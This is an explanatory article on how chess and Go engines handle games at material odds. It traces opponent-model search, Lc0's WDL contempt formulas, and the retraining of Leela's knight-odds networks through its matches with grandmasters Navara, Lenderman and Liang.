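Kaissa's decision follows from how alpha-beta search treats the opponent. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) traces this treatment to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Shannon assumed that both players evaluate and search in the same way, and that a program should look for the best move against such an opponent. These assumptions made sense while programs were weaker than the average player.

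By 1992, programmers had seen several engines give up material to avoid a mate their opponents could not have found. They added corrections by hand. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had a built-in bias against trading pieces, which kept positions complicated. Programmers also filled opening books with traps.

A test that Kaufman ran before Komodo's 2015 matches shows how much the effect of knight odds depends on the opponent. *13 years of computer chess* (Kaufman and Laskos, 2015) reports that the latest Komodo gave knight odds to the earlier Komodo 8 and managed three draws in 404 games. That score of 0.37% corresponds to a deficit of about 970 Elo, even though the newer version was stronger. Against unrelated engines, Kaufman had estimated the knight at about 700 Elo, under somewhat different conditions. His explanation was that two versions of one engine rate the same positions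 as bad, so the weaker one rarely makes a mistake the stronger one can use, while unrelated engines more often play moves the other did not predict.

Laskos tested a simple form of contempt in the same discussion. Komodo played without its c2 and f2 pawns against a copy of itself that had one sixth of the time. He ran 500 games with each setting:

| Full-time Komodo (two pawns down) | Copy with less time | Result for full-time Komodo |
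|---|---|---|
| neutral about draws | neutral about draws | −21 Elo |
| neutral about draws | counts a draw as +0.50 pawns | −65 Elo |
| counts a draw as −0.75 pawns | counts a draw as +0.50 pawns | +12 Elo |

Only the odds-giver's contempt setting changed between the last two rows, and the odds-giver gained 77 Elo. About half the games were drawn, so the gain is about five times the standard error of the difference. Kaufman thought the neutral engine did badly because it accepted a repetition as soon as it had nearly caught up, when it should have played on against a weaker opponent. But against another engine, Nebula 2, Komodo did worse at knight odds with contempt set to 150 than with 100 or none. Kaufman suspected that it had become passive to avoid exchanges.

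Leela's tree search is based on the same assumption about the opponent, but a short search applies it less strictly. The chess programmer Muller explains why in *Search Question* (2024). In the basic form of the method, a position's value is an average over the replies examined, weighted by how often the search visited each one, so bad replies affect the value until the search has established that they are bad.

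Suppose a losing engine can set a trap. The opponent has one correct reply, which leaves the engine with an estimated score of 0.02, and two errors, which each leave it with 0.50. If the search visits each reply ten times, the trap's average score is 0.34. After 1,000 visits, 980 of them to the correct reply, the average is about 0.03. If a quiet alternative is worth 0.05 whatever the opponent does, the engine sets the trap after the short search but not after the long one. Against a person who errs one time in five, the trap is worth 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.116, so the short search leads to the better choice. Muller had not studied Leela's code, but later tests of the odds bots did show that more search could make them play worse.

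### Searching with a model of the opponent

Researchers had worked on this problem long before the odds bots. Jansen studied what he called speculative play, which means choosing moves by the errors they are likely to provoke. He analysed it with a small model in which each player has one correct move and one mistake. The agent loses an amount *a* if it plays its mistake and regains an amount *b* if the opponent makes one. His first rule is that the agent can gain from playing its mistake only if *a* is smaller than *b*.

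The rule can be made more exact. If the opponent errs with probability *p* after the correct move and *r* after the inferior one, the inferior move scores more on average when

(r − p) × b > a.

In a balanced position, *a* may be half a point or more, so a speculative move is worth playing only if it makes the opponent much more likely to err. In an objectively lost position, no move changes the theoretical result, so *a* is zero and any increase in the chance of an error helps. Speculative play is therefore safest in the positions where an odds-giver starts.

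Jansen built a program to defend with the rook in the endgame of queen against rook, which the queen usually wins but people find difficult. The program used common human rules of thumb to predict where its opponents would go wrong. People made larger errors on average against it than against a standard program that used a database of every position's theoretical result. The endgame has only four pieces, so the experiment shows that predicting human errors can work but not how to do it on a full board.

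Hiroyuki Iida and colleagues developed a general method called opponent-model search in the 1990s. On its own turns, the engine picks the move with the best value, as usual. On the opponent's turns, it uses a model of the opponent's evaluation to predict their move, then takes its own value for the resulting position. David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch worked on learning such a model in a paper that the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 1993.

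*Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search* (2001) covers a case very close to Kaissa's. It assumes that the opponent evaluates positions the same way but searches less deeply. If Kaissa had modelled Duchess as searching fewer than nine half-moves, it would have predicted a reply other than the queen sacrifice and would have moved its king.

The method has two drawbacks. First, a search with two different evaluations cannot skip as many lines as alpha-beta can, according to a result by Richard Korf that Jansen cites. The 2001 article found an efficient shortcut for its narrower case, and tests in the board game Othello supported the strategy. Second, a wrong prediction can lead the engine into a line that refutes its move. A probabilistic version, which Donkers and two colleagues published in 2000, allows for uncertainty about the opponent.

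None of this had much effect on the leading engines, which developers tested mainly against other engines. In the 2014 forum thread *Human killer engine*, JBNielsen summarised Jansen's 1990 chapter and concluded that chess programs had made almost no progress since then in playing against people.

### Evaluations that no longer separate the moves

Even with a good idea of its opponent, an engine has trouble telling one losing move from another if it evaluates positions by expected score. Suppose a pawn is worth 200 Elo between equally strong engines. In a level position, giving up half a pawn lowers the expected score from 50% to 36%. For a side that is already five pawns down, it lowers the score from 0.32% to 0.18%. The difference between keeping the half pawn and losing it shrinks from 14 percentage points to 0.14, although a human opponent might find one of the resulting positions much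 harder to win than the other.

In Leela's search, the exploration bonus can outweigh a difference that small. Suppose a position has 10,000 visits, and 2,000 of them went to a move with a policy probability of 0.2. With the exploration constant set to 1, the move's bonus is 0.2 × 100 / 2,001, or about 0.01, which is several times the gap in value between the two losing moves. The search then distributes its visits roughly in proportion to the policy, and the engine plays the move its network suggested before any calculation. This example only applies the formula, and it would take an experiment to find out how often the effect decides real games.

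Muller considers the extreme case of an engine that knows only whether each position is won, drawn or lost. It would never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, but it would choose at random among moves that kept the same result, so it would put no pressure on its opponent and would play very poorly. He argues that much of what a useful evaluation measures is the number of ways the opponent can go wrong.

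An evaluation in pawns does not flatten in this way, since half a pawn counts the same however bad the position is. But it can fail to reflect how hard a position is to win, most clearly when pieces are exchanged. At knight odds, the textbook values give the odds-receiver 39 points of material and the odds-giver 36, a ratio of 1.08. If the sides exchange queens and all the rooks, the count is 20 to 17, or 1.18. If the bishops and remaining knights also go, the odds-receiver has a knight and eight pawns against eight pawns, a ratio of 1.38. The difference is still three points, but the odds-giver now has only a king and pawns to oppose the extra knight.

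Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that the side with less material should avoid exchanges because being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four. Another forum member had suggested that this works against people but probably not against engines. Kaufman disagreed. In his team's tests, the odds bots did far better than any normal engine when giving odds to bots trained on human games. He thought their advantage over normal engines was smaller against traditional opponents, but still clear. If so, some of the mistakes normal engines make when giving odds have nothing to do with human psychology.

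Pawn exchanges are a partial exception. A king and knight alone cannot force mate, so an odds-giver that is a knight down can draw by removing every pawn.

Engines make the opposite error when they receive odds. Kaufman observed in 2015 that older programs with a large material advantage kept playing normal chess and accepted huge complications to improve their evaluation by a hundredth of a pawn. A person would exchange pieces and win slowly, as Smerdon did. The engines' error is probably one reason Dragon's result at knight odds against the old Rybka overstated what it could do against grandmasters. Kaufman concluded that an engine's games against weaker versions of itself predict human results better than its games against unrelated engines.

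### Positions that are equal only for the engine

The gap between an engine's evaluation of a position and how hard people find it can be measured, at least in balanced positions. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, July 2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. People had reached each one at least 1,000 times on Lichess in the first half of October 2025. The study used 16.1 million occurrences from that month.

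Park used the players' ratings and the time control to estimate White's expected score. He called the average difference between the actual and expected scores a position's skew. To rule out chance, he randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games between players in the same group. He also compared each position only with others from the same opening, so that a generally favourable opening could not produce the result.

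The skews in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). A slope of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 would mean that the skews carried over in full. Skews from October predicted those of June 2026 with a slope of 0.90. Among June games between accounts absent from the October sample, the slope was 1.01.

Most of the skews were small, with a median of about two percentage points. In 71 positions, both groups showed a skew in the same direction of at least five points, roughly the effect of a 50-point rating advantage. These included both sharp, tactical positions and quiet ones. Small differences in Stockfish's evaluation within the band explained only about 2% of the variation between positions in the same opening.

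In the 71 positions, the side that tended to do worse also spent longer on its move, an average of 4.2 seconds compared with 2.5 seconds for the other side.

The study cannot show that the positions themselves cause the skewed results. People choose their openings, and the side that does better may know the line, which would also explain its faster moves. Park therefore calls the result observational and plans an experiment that assigns players to positions at random. The positions are also level and come from the first 20 moves, so the results don't directly measure how a player does when a knight down. But an engine that compares these positions by evaluation alone would choose among them almost arbitrarily, even where human results differ by five points or more.

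### Positions that were rare in training

A neural network can also misjudge a position. The clearest evidence comes from puzzles composed or collected to confuse engines. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) retrained AlphaZero at Google DeepMind and tested it on 53 such puzzles. Many were fortresses, or resembled a puzzle associated with the physicist Roger Penrose in which one side has far more material but cannot make progress. With a million simulations per move, AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the 53 puzzles.

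The researchers then let the engine start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It solved 96.23% of them. On a second set of 15 long puzzles, its score rose from 11.76% to 76.47%.

Because AlphaZero had practised on the test positions, two further tests measured whether it had learned anything more general. It solved 88.24% when trained on a random part of the first set and tested on the rest, but only 11.76% when trained on a single Penrose position and tested on another. Practice helped with similar positions but carried over poorly to different ones.

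In one of the positions, White had two legal moves and both drew, but the original network's value predicted a win for White. Search corrected this to a draw. In the original Penrose position, the policy gave all legal moves about the same probability, although some drew and others lost, and search still incorrectly predicted a loss.

Zahavy and colleagues chose puzzles that engines were known to fail, and for this part of the work they trained a weaker AlphaZero with a faster set-up. An ordinary opening position with one knight missing is much less strange than those puzzles, so a network's errors there are probably smaller. The experiment shows that self-play can leave large gaps in a strong network, and that training on the positions self-play missed can close them.

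It is less clear how much these gaps contributed to Leela's poor odds play. Strong players found Leela's early networks good at odds and the later ones bad. Further training on balanced games may have made the networks less reliable in other positions. Alternatively, the later networks may have evaluated a missing knight more accurately, so that all their moves looked equally hopeless. The success of retrained networks does not settle the question. According to Caleb Bash, in the same discussion as Blass, the knight-odds network favours moves that score well against an opponent of human strength, so the retraining changed more than its familiarity with the positions.

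The rarity of lost positions in training also cannot explain the older failures, because people wrote and tuned the evaluations that Kaissa, Rybka and Komodo 9 used. Kaissa evaluated its position correctly, and its mistake came from an assumption about Duchess.

### The same trouble in handicap Go

Go players have long used handicaps, in which the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. When programs began to use Monte Carlo tree search in the 2000s, they became much stronger in even games but played handicap games strangely. They maximised the probability of winning, but with a large handicap nearly all their simulated games had the same winner. A program that was far behind made desperate moves, and one that was far ahead gave away points until its lead was in danger.

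Petr Baudiš, who wrote the Go program Pachi, described a remedy in 2011. Go is scored by points, and White normally receives a few extra points, called komi, because Black moves first. Baudiš's *dynamic komi* changed this number inside the search. A program 30 points behind might search as though it only needed to come within 20. Some simulations then succeeded and others failed, so the program could again tell better moves from worse ones. The target moved towards the real one as the game went on. Baudiš found that this improved play in handicap games.

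David Wu's program KataGo, released in 2019, dealt with the problem mainly through training. Its network learned to predict the final margin as well as the winner, and its search gave the margin some weight, so a move that reduced a hopeless deficit still counted as better. Some of its self-play games began with extra black stones or an unusual komi. Later training also included games in which one side searched more than the other. The network received this difference as an input so that KataGo could learn to play against a weaker opponent.

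Chess programmers could copy the uneven training games more easily than the shifted target, because a Go program can move the score by a few points, while chess has only a win, a draw and a loss. The nearest equivalent is WDL contempt, which changes the engine's estimates of how likely each result is.

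## Telling Leela that its opponent is weaker, 2023 to early 2024

In July 2023, version 0.30 of Lc0, the program that runs Leela's networks, introduced WDL contempt. The user enters one player's rating and the rating gap between the players, and the program adjusts the win/draw/loss (WDL) estimates in its search to match. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* presents the feature mainly as a tool for analysing games and choosing openings against weaker or stronger opponents, and lists odds games last, as a niche use.

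The developers had tried a simpler idea in March 2020, a "draw score" that made a draw worth more or less than half a point. It hardly changed Leela's choice of openings. A draw score gives every draw the same value, much like the contempt setting that Laskos tested in Komodo. WDL contempt instead changes the estimated probability of each result, by an amount that depends on the position.

### From a rating gap to new probabilities

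The calculation starts from the network's probabilities of a win, W, and a loss, L. It converts them to

a = ln(1/L − 1) and b = ln(1/W − 1)

and combines these into

s = 2 / (a + b) and mu = (a − b) / (a + b).

Here mu is the advantage and s is the spread of likely results around it. One can picture the result of a game as a point on a line, where anything above +1 is a win, anything below −1 is a loss and anything in between is a draw. At mu = +1 the chance of winning is exactly 50%, which matches Stockfish's convention for an evaluation of +1.0.

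Contempt then moves the centre:

mu′ = mu + k × s²

The number k grows with the assumed rating gap. The new probabilities are

W′ = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − mu′)/s)) and L′ = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + mu′)/s)),

and whatever remains is the chance of a draw.

The squared spread was also used to measure how sharp a position is. ChessEngineLab reported in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* that the formula came from an Lc0 developer who was working on contempt. Ajedrecista wrote it out in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* and connected it to older formulas for testing engines. Oliver Roese, a member of the same forum as Ajedrecista, traced the underlying model to Bayeselo, Rémi Coulom's program for calculating ratings, which has a separate parameter for how often games end in draws.

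Suppose Leela is a knight down and its network gives it a 2% chance of winning, 18% of drawing and 80% of losing. Then:

- a = ln(0.25) = −1.39 and b = ln(49) = 3.89
- s = 2 / 2.51 = 0.80 and mu = −5.28 / 2.51 = −2.11
- with k = 1, the shift is 0.80² = 0.64, so mu′ = −1.47
- the new chances are 4.3% for a win, 31.4% for a draw and 64.3% for a loss

Leela's expected score rises from 11% to 20%. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on human-like chess networks, explains that the search works with a single number, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. This number is Q in Leela's rule for distributing visits, and it rises from −0.78 to −0.60.

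A shift of k = 1 is fairly mild. In a level position where the network predicts a 58% chance of a draw, it would raise the expected score from 50% to 62.5%, equivalent to a lead of about 90 Elo.

The program can also change s, the spread. Networks trained on self-play predict more draws than people produce, so the program widens the spread when the user enters a lower rating for the players. This rating is called the calibration Elo, which Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* defines as the strength of the active side, adjusted for the time control. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* applies the calibration Elo and contempt to a single game. Setting the calibration Elo to 2800 lowered the estimated chance of a draw. Adding a contempt of 100 for Black then raised Black's estimated winning chances and lowered White's.

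### Why uncertain positions gain most

With s held fixed, the formulas simplify to multiplying the odds of winning, W / (1 − W), by e^(k × s) and dividing the odds of losing by the same number. The same rating gap therefore changes the odds more when the spread is wide. The table applies k = 1 to the example above and to two other positions with the same expected score.

| Position | Win / draw / loss before | s | Win / draw / loss after | Expected score |
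|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.1% / 21.8% / 78.1% | 0.35 | 0.1% / 28.4% / 71.4% | 11% → 14% |
| The example | 2% / 18% / 80% | 0.80 | 4.3% / 31.4% / 64.3% | 11% → 20% |
| Sharp | 4.5% / 13% / 82.5% | 1.33 | 15.1% / 29.4% / 55.5% | 11% → 30% |

Leela's values for these positions are equal without contempt, but adding it makes the sharp one clearly best, even though that position starts with the highest chance of losing. Roese pointed out that ranking positions by s gives the same order as ranking them by W × L / D, where D is the chance of a draw. A position therefore ranks high when both sides could still win and a draw is unlikely.

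The square in the formula makes sense if errors accumulate over a game. Suppose n moves remain on which either player might make a mistake. The better player gains a little on each move on average, so the total gain grows in proportion to n. Random errors partly cancel out, so the spread grows only with the square root of n. The expected gain is then proportional to the square of the spread. Kaufman (2024), in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, argues less formally that the odds-giver should avoid drawish positions because it probably makes smaller errors on each move.

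Two of ChessEngineLab's examples show how large the differences can be. In a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White was down a piece and three pawns, but Black had great trouble developing. Stockfish evaluated the position at about −0.5, and the squared spread was 1.8. Another position with the same evaluation had a squared spread of only 0.14, so a given contempt would shift mu 13 times as far in the first position as in the second.

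In the other example, a level position from one of ChessEngineLab's own games had a squared spread of 0.31, which fell to 0.16 once the queens and rooks were exchanged. Contempt would then be worth about half as much, so it favors keeping pieces on without a separate rule like Deep Thought's bias against trades.

It also allows exceptions. Sadler (2024) found in *GM David Navara* that Leela often exchanged pieces at knight odds when this removed an active enemy piece and left the others stuck behind pawns. In a blitz game he annotates, Leela traded a pair of bishops early, advanced its pawns on both wings and trapped a black rook in the middle of the board. Along the way, it passed up a chance to win back material because that would have weakened its control of the position.

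Contempt also helps the engine distinguish between moves in losing positions, where evaluations are nearly equal. In the earlier example of a side five pawns down, losing another half pawn reduced the expected score from 0.32% to 0.18%. If that side were 500 Elo stronger than its opponent, the scores would be 5.3% and 3.1%. The gap between the two moves would grow from 0.14 percentage points to 2.3, large enough to affect the search.

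### Where the setting fails

When contempt is set too high, Leela gives similarly high evaluations to favourable positions of different quality. In January 2023 an early version with the new contempt lost to Cheese, a much weaker engine, at the Top Chess Engine Championship. Engler (2023), in *Cheese*, explains that the assumed rating gap was 660 Elo and that Leela used 60% of it. Playing Black, Leela estimated its chance of winning at 80% when its prepared opening ended, and the estimate was still 80% after it had made several unsound sacrifices. The developers then capped the gap at 420 Elo.

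Muller objected in the same discussion that contempt should discourage an engine from simplifying too early but never encourage it to give away material, because a larger advantage is always better against the same opponent. Part of the problem was that Leela started from a level position, so contempt pushed its evaluation up towards a region where most moves looked good enough. At knight odds the evaluation starts near the bottom of its range, so the same push moves it towards the middle, where moves differ most.

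Leela's play depends on the players' assumed strength as well as the rating gap between them. In his guide to the feature, Sadler notes that the same contempt has a stronger effect at lower ratings. One of his readers set the calibration Elo to 1800 and saw Leela move its king out to c3 and back to c2 within the first eight moves. Sadler also passes on the developers' warning that a contempt of 400 was already close to too high for analysis.

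Contempt does not change the policy, so the network still suggests moves as if the opponent were its equal. A short search may therefore never try the move that contempt would favour, which is why the developers advised at least 10,000 nodes when using contempt for analysis. For example, a surprising sacrifice may have a policy probability of only 1%. With the exploration constant set to 1, the bonus for trying it for the first time is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 after 100 visits to the position, and 1.0 after 10,000.

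The setting also doesn't predict which mistakes a person will make. The search still looks for the opponent's best replies, including combinations far too difficult for a player with the rating entered. Engler noted that contempt has no effect once the outcome is certain, so it would not have stopped Kaissa from giving up its rook to avoid a forced mate. WDL contempt is therefore a much cruder model of the opponent than the ones Jansen and Iida studied. It assumes that a weaker player's position will get worse wherever it can, and treats all players with the same rating alike.

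### The first knight-odds bot

The developers' July 2023 article suggested a calibration Elo of 2700 and a contempt of 250 for knight odds. In their tests, Leela played reasonably with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poorly when the missing piece was a bishop that would have started blocked by its own pawns.

The suggested contempt was probably stronger than it looked. Sadler reports a bug in version 0.30 that roughly doubled contempt for ratings below 2800, so a setting of 250 would have acted more like 500.

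The bot LeelaKnightOdds opened on Lichess in November 2023. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, it ran on a laptop graphics card at about 25,000 nodes per second and used an ordinary network from the T81 series. The developers set Leela's rating to 3300 and its human opponent's to 2800. Some randomness in the first six moves kept people from repeating the same opening, and Leela moved fairly quickly. The developers expected it to perform at around 2600 in games of five minutes plus three seconds per move, and aimed it at players rated above 2400.

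Kaufman helped choose the contempt, and the team kept changing it:

| Date | Network | Calibration Elo | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (suggested) | any strong network | 2700 | 250 |
| November 2023 | T81 | 3300 | 500 |
| December 2023 | 816730 | 3700 | 1000 |
| Early 2024 | 816730 | 3300 | 450 |
| March 2024 (planned for Navara) | BT4 | 3200 | 200 |

These numbers are not all comparable, because the program changed too. The release notes in Leela Chess Zero's *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.31.0-rc1* list a new Elo model, closer to human ratings, and a fix for networks that predicted many draws, on which contempt had too little effect. The new version also let users change the previously fixed upper limit on s. This limit stops a very uncertain estimate from being shifted enormously. Still, the team evidently found no obvious value for contempt and tuned it largely by watching games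 against people.

By late December 2023 the bot had played more than 1,500 games. Kaufman (2023) reports in *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* that it beat an anonymous grandmaster 13–2 at 8'+3". Kaufman himself had managed one win and a couple of draws in his last 20 or more games at 10'+5" or slower. One player with a Lichess rapid rating of 2008 had lost 110 games in a row, most of them at 10'+5", despite starting each with an extra knight.

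In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave estimates by time control, based on games against strong players:

| Time control | Games | Lichess performance | Approximate FIDE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, 5'+5" or slower | about 200 | 2800 | 2630 |
| Blitz, 3'+2" to 5'+3" | about 140 | 3000 | 2700 |
| Bullet, 1'+1" | about 180 | above 3400 | beyond the human scale |

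The bullet result was 178 wins, two draws and no losses against opponents with an average rating of 2560. When a score is that close to 100%, a single game can change the performance rating a lot. One more win in place of a draw would have raised it by about 120 points.

The developers' explanation for the trend across time controls was that a person with more time makes fewer of the errors the bot needs, while the bot gains much less from thinking longer. Any player good enough to beat the bot in slow games should therefore have a "fair" time control at which the two are evenly matched. The developers guessed that for strong grandmasters it was in the blitz range.

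They cautioned that some games ended because a player ran out of time, some opponents had inaccurate ratings, and few had FIDE ratings of 2500 or more. The games were also casual, with no prize and often no preparation by the opponents.

Sadler's figures for the month up to the end of March 2024 cover many more games. Without the b1 knight, Leela scored 1,034.5 points from 1,123 games, a performance rating of 2818 against opponents averaging 2389. Without the g1 knight, it scored 237.5 from 245, a performance rating of 2901 against opponents averaging 2306. Leela's rating was 83 points higher without the g1 knight, and Dragon also did better without that knight in its match with Wirig.

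The team soon offered larger handicaps. Early in 2024 it added two bots that started without a queen. One faced an opponent missing a knight and had an estimated Lichess rapid rating of 2250. The other faced a full set of pieces and was estimated at 1800. A rook-odds bot followed on 29 February, estimated at 2650 as White and 2500 as Black. These bots used the same form of contempt but smaller networks.

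### David Navara, March 2024

The bot had not yet played a public match against a grandmaster. David Navara, the top-ranked Czech player, agreed to ten games on 30 March 2024. His FIDE ratings were 2669 in classical chess, 2701 in rapid and 2688 in blitz, and according to Kaufman nobody stronger had publicly faced an engine at knight odds. Naphthalin (2024) announced the terms in *Leela vs GM David Navara*. Leela would play White and start without one knight, alternating between the b1 and g1 knights from game to game. The first games would give each side five minutes plus three seconds per move, and the time control could then change to keep the match close.

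Leela ran on a computer with four high-end graphics cards and used BT4, the team's standard large network. No one had trained the network for odds games. Kaufman, who posts in the thread as lkaufman, thought Navara would be the underdog at 5'+3" and guessed that 10'+2" would be about even. He based this on 24 games that the same network had played at 5'+3" against players with Lichess blitz ratings above 2500. Leela won 19, drew three and lost two, a performance rating of 2956. Navara's Lichess blitz rating was 2876. But Kaufman warned that Navara had more reason to play seriously than people who challenged the bot for fun.

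Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand, since his database software could not handle the unusual starting position. He worked out a solid way to develop his pieces and set himself five rules. After he won the first two games easily, the players switched to a faster time control of three minutes plus two seconds per move, the opposite of what Kaufman had expected.

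Navara won game three and lost game four, where he kept a winning advantage for a long time but could not simplify the position and ran low on time. On move 39 Leela pushed a pawn to d5, which opened the e-file for its rooks. Navara was still winning, but he had to find accurate moves with very little time. After the players exchanged rooks, Leela advanced a pawn to g6, which shut the black king in on the back rank. It then recaptured on d5 with its c-pawn, which opened a diagonal for its bishop to attack an undefended knight on a6.

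Navara lost the knight but took pawns in return and came out two pawns ahead. The extra pawns did not help, because his king could not escape. Leela's other bishop gave check from a3, Navara blocked on d6 with his remaining knight, and Leela attacked that knight again with a rook. Leela took the knight on the next move and won the game on move 63.

Navara won the fifth game by exchanging pieces until Leela had no counterplay, then invading with a knight and winning the a-pawn. In the sixth he reached an endgame with a knight and pawns against pawns alone. Leela gave away the last two pawns it could move. When Navara's king took the second, Leela had no legal move, and the game was drawn by stalemate.

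For game seven Navara shortened the time control again, to 3'+1", and lost on time when his position was already worse. In game eight he blundered a bishop but held a draw with a rook and knight against a queen. He then won the last two games without giving Leela any real chances.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the final score as six wins for Navara, two losses and two draws. He won both games at 5'+3", then won four, lost one and drew one at 3'+2", but scored only half a point in the two games at 3'+1". That fits the idea of a fair time control, though two games are very little evidence.

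Leela's three points from ten correspond to a performance of about 2730 on the Lichess scale, more than 200 points below Kaufman's pre-match figure. If that figure had been right, Leela should have scored about six. The shortfall is roughly two and a half standard errors, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain it. Navara's preparation and motivation probably account for much of it, and the bot's earlier results had come mostly against weaker players.

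An ordinary network had taken points at knight odds from a grandmaster rated nearly 2700, though only in blitz. A few years earlier, strong players had found Leela's ordinary networks hopeless at giving odds. The improvement suggests that those networks were already good enough at chess to create problems for an opponent from a lost position, and that much of the trouble was how the search valued the results. It does not show how much contempt contributed by itself, because the networks, opening book and hardware had also improved.

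Before the match, the programmer Andrew Grant had asked in Kaufman's thread whether the team would use a network trained specially for knight odds, which he thought should be an easy improvement. Uri Blass replied that such a network would be hard to test, since one that did better against engines at knight odds might not do better against people. Kaufman had generally found that changes that helped against engines also helped against people, though not by the same number of Elo points. He expected a specially trained network to make Leela even stronger, because one had already made Dragon stronger.

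## Retraining the network on games a piece down, 2024

Within six months of Navara's win, the Leela team had the kind of specially trained network Grant had asked about. Contributors took a strong existing network and continued its training on games that began with a white knight missing. According to Marcogio9, Leela's original set-up with contempt played those games against an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network ran on a separate Lichess account from September 2024 and moved to the main knight-odds bot at the end of October.

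### Training games between unequal players

The fullest account of the training comes from Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and from Kolby Mcgowan, a contributor who answered questions in the same thread. Most of the people who did the work use only online names. Marcus98 trained the knight-odds networks and later a combined one for knight and rook odds. Noah trained the first successful queen-odds network. Training each network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Kaufman thinks training from scratch would take millions, though it might produce a stronger network.

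The opponents were also neural networks. The team began with Maia 1900, Maia 2200 and two called Elite 1 and Elite 2, then trained some of its own. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, Maia predicts what a person of a given rating would play, including many of the mistakes, rather than looking for the best move. Its creators introduced it in 2020, and the current version covers Lichess ratings from 600 to 2600.

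Mcgowan generated games for queen, rook and two-knight odds by having an odds network or another Leela network start without the relevant pieces and play a human-like network. The two networks never switched colours. The table compares this method with the self-play that produced the original networks.

| | Ordinary self-play | Odds training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a network that knows only the rules | a strong Leela network |
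| First position | both sides have all their pieces | White is missing one or more |
| Players | the same network on both sides | Leela as White, a human-like network as Black |
| Policy learns | strong moves for both colours | odds play for White, human-like moves for Black |
| Value learns | results between equals | results against a human-like opponent |
| Games | millions | 100,000 to 500,000 |

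*On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes an earlier case of training a network on games played by other networks. One family of Leela networks was trained by self-play, and a second was trained on the first family's game records. The second family was stronger, and the team used it in tournaments. The odds networks, by contrast, were trained on games between very unequal players.

Training against a weaker opponent changes what the network's value means. Suppose a certain kind of position turns up in 100 training games, and Leela wins 30, draws 20 and loses 50. The average result, 0.40, is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so training moves the value towards 0.40. In self-play the same position might score 0.02, because an opponent as strong as Leela would almost always win it.

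Contempt also raises the value of lost positions, but it raises any two by the same amount if they have the same win, draw and loss probabilities. Black's most natural move might lose a piece in one of them and win easily in the other. Leela could then score 35% from the first in its training games and 10% from the second, and a retrained network can learn the difference.

The policy for Black affects the search. Suppose Black has a natural reply that lets Leela back into the game and a surprising one that refutes Leela's idea. An ordinary network might give each a probability of 40%, and the search would look at both almost immediately. If the retrained network gives the natural reply 80% and the refutation 1%, and the search starts with the same value for both, Leela's rule for distributing visits makes it try the natural reply about 80 times before it tries the refutation once. After a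 short search the idea still looks good, and against a person it may well be. A longer search would find the refutation anyway, so the team limits the number of nodes per move.

This is close to the opponent-model search that Iida and others studied in the 1990s, except that one network both evaluates positions and predicts the opponent's moves. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, said that Maia is used only in training. The commenter, who was unsure of some details, also believed that Maia keeps no memory of the game and is not given the time control. If so, Leela could not have learned from these games how people play when short of time, although its results against people are best at fast time controls.

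Because Leela was always White, the network learned that White plays like an engine and Black like a person. If it played Black without correction, it would reverse the roles. Leela therefore needed a special version of the program to give odds as Black. This version swaps the colours before the network evaluates a position.

### Lenderman and Liang

The first results came from Lichess games that Kaufman reported in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*. He counted the new network's games at 3'+2" or slower against people with Lichess ratings of at least 2400. Leela moved at bullet speed or faster in these games. By 7 October 2024 it had won 164, drawn five and lost none. He put its performance rating at nearly 3300, about 300 points above the estimate for the contempt version in blitz earlier that year.

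Because the score was so high, at 98.5%, one loss in place of a win would have lowered the rating estimate by about 60 points. The opponents were also casual players, and earlier games against such players had led Kaufman to expect too much of the bot against Navara. A match against a grandmaster was a better test.

Aleksandr Lenderman, who had already played Komodo at odds, was the first grandmaster to play the retrained Leela. In an unofficial match at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. According to a forum count, Leela won 19 of 24 games, drew three and lost two, and Lenderman started playing too fast after the first ten. The longer record may include games from outside the 18-game match, but Leela's scores are nearly the same, 83% and 85%.

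Dragon had scored 33% in its three knight-odds matches at this time control, against grandmasters with an average rating of 2490. Lenderman was rated about 2500, so the new Leela did roughly 400 Elo better against him than Dragon had in those matches. Leela's score over eighteen games has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and even a score two standard errors lower would be double Dragon's. But the two engines had different networks and searches, so the comparison measures the whole improvement from Dragon to the new Leela.

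The match with Awonder Liang in December 2024 is more informative about the effect of retraining. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (2024) gives his FIDE rating as 2687, which put him 42nd in the world, and calls the match the first official event for a specialised odds network. Under the terms Kaufman announced, the first player to win six games would win the match. Liang could ask for a different time control after every two games. They started with ten minutes each plus five seconds per move, and Leela played alternately without its b1 knight and its g1 knight.

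Liang won one game and drew one at 10'+5", then drew both games at 8'+3". In the remaining ten games, at 3'+2", he drew four and lost six. Leela finished with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Nine months earlier, Navara, rated only 18 points below Liang, had beaten the previous version.

| | Navara, March 2024 | Liang, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | ordinary, with contempt | retrained for odds |
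| Leela's score, slower than 3'+2" | 0 from 2 | 1.5 from 4 |
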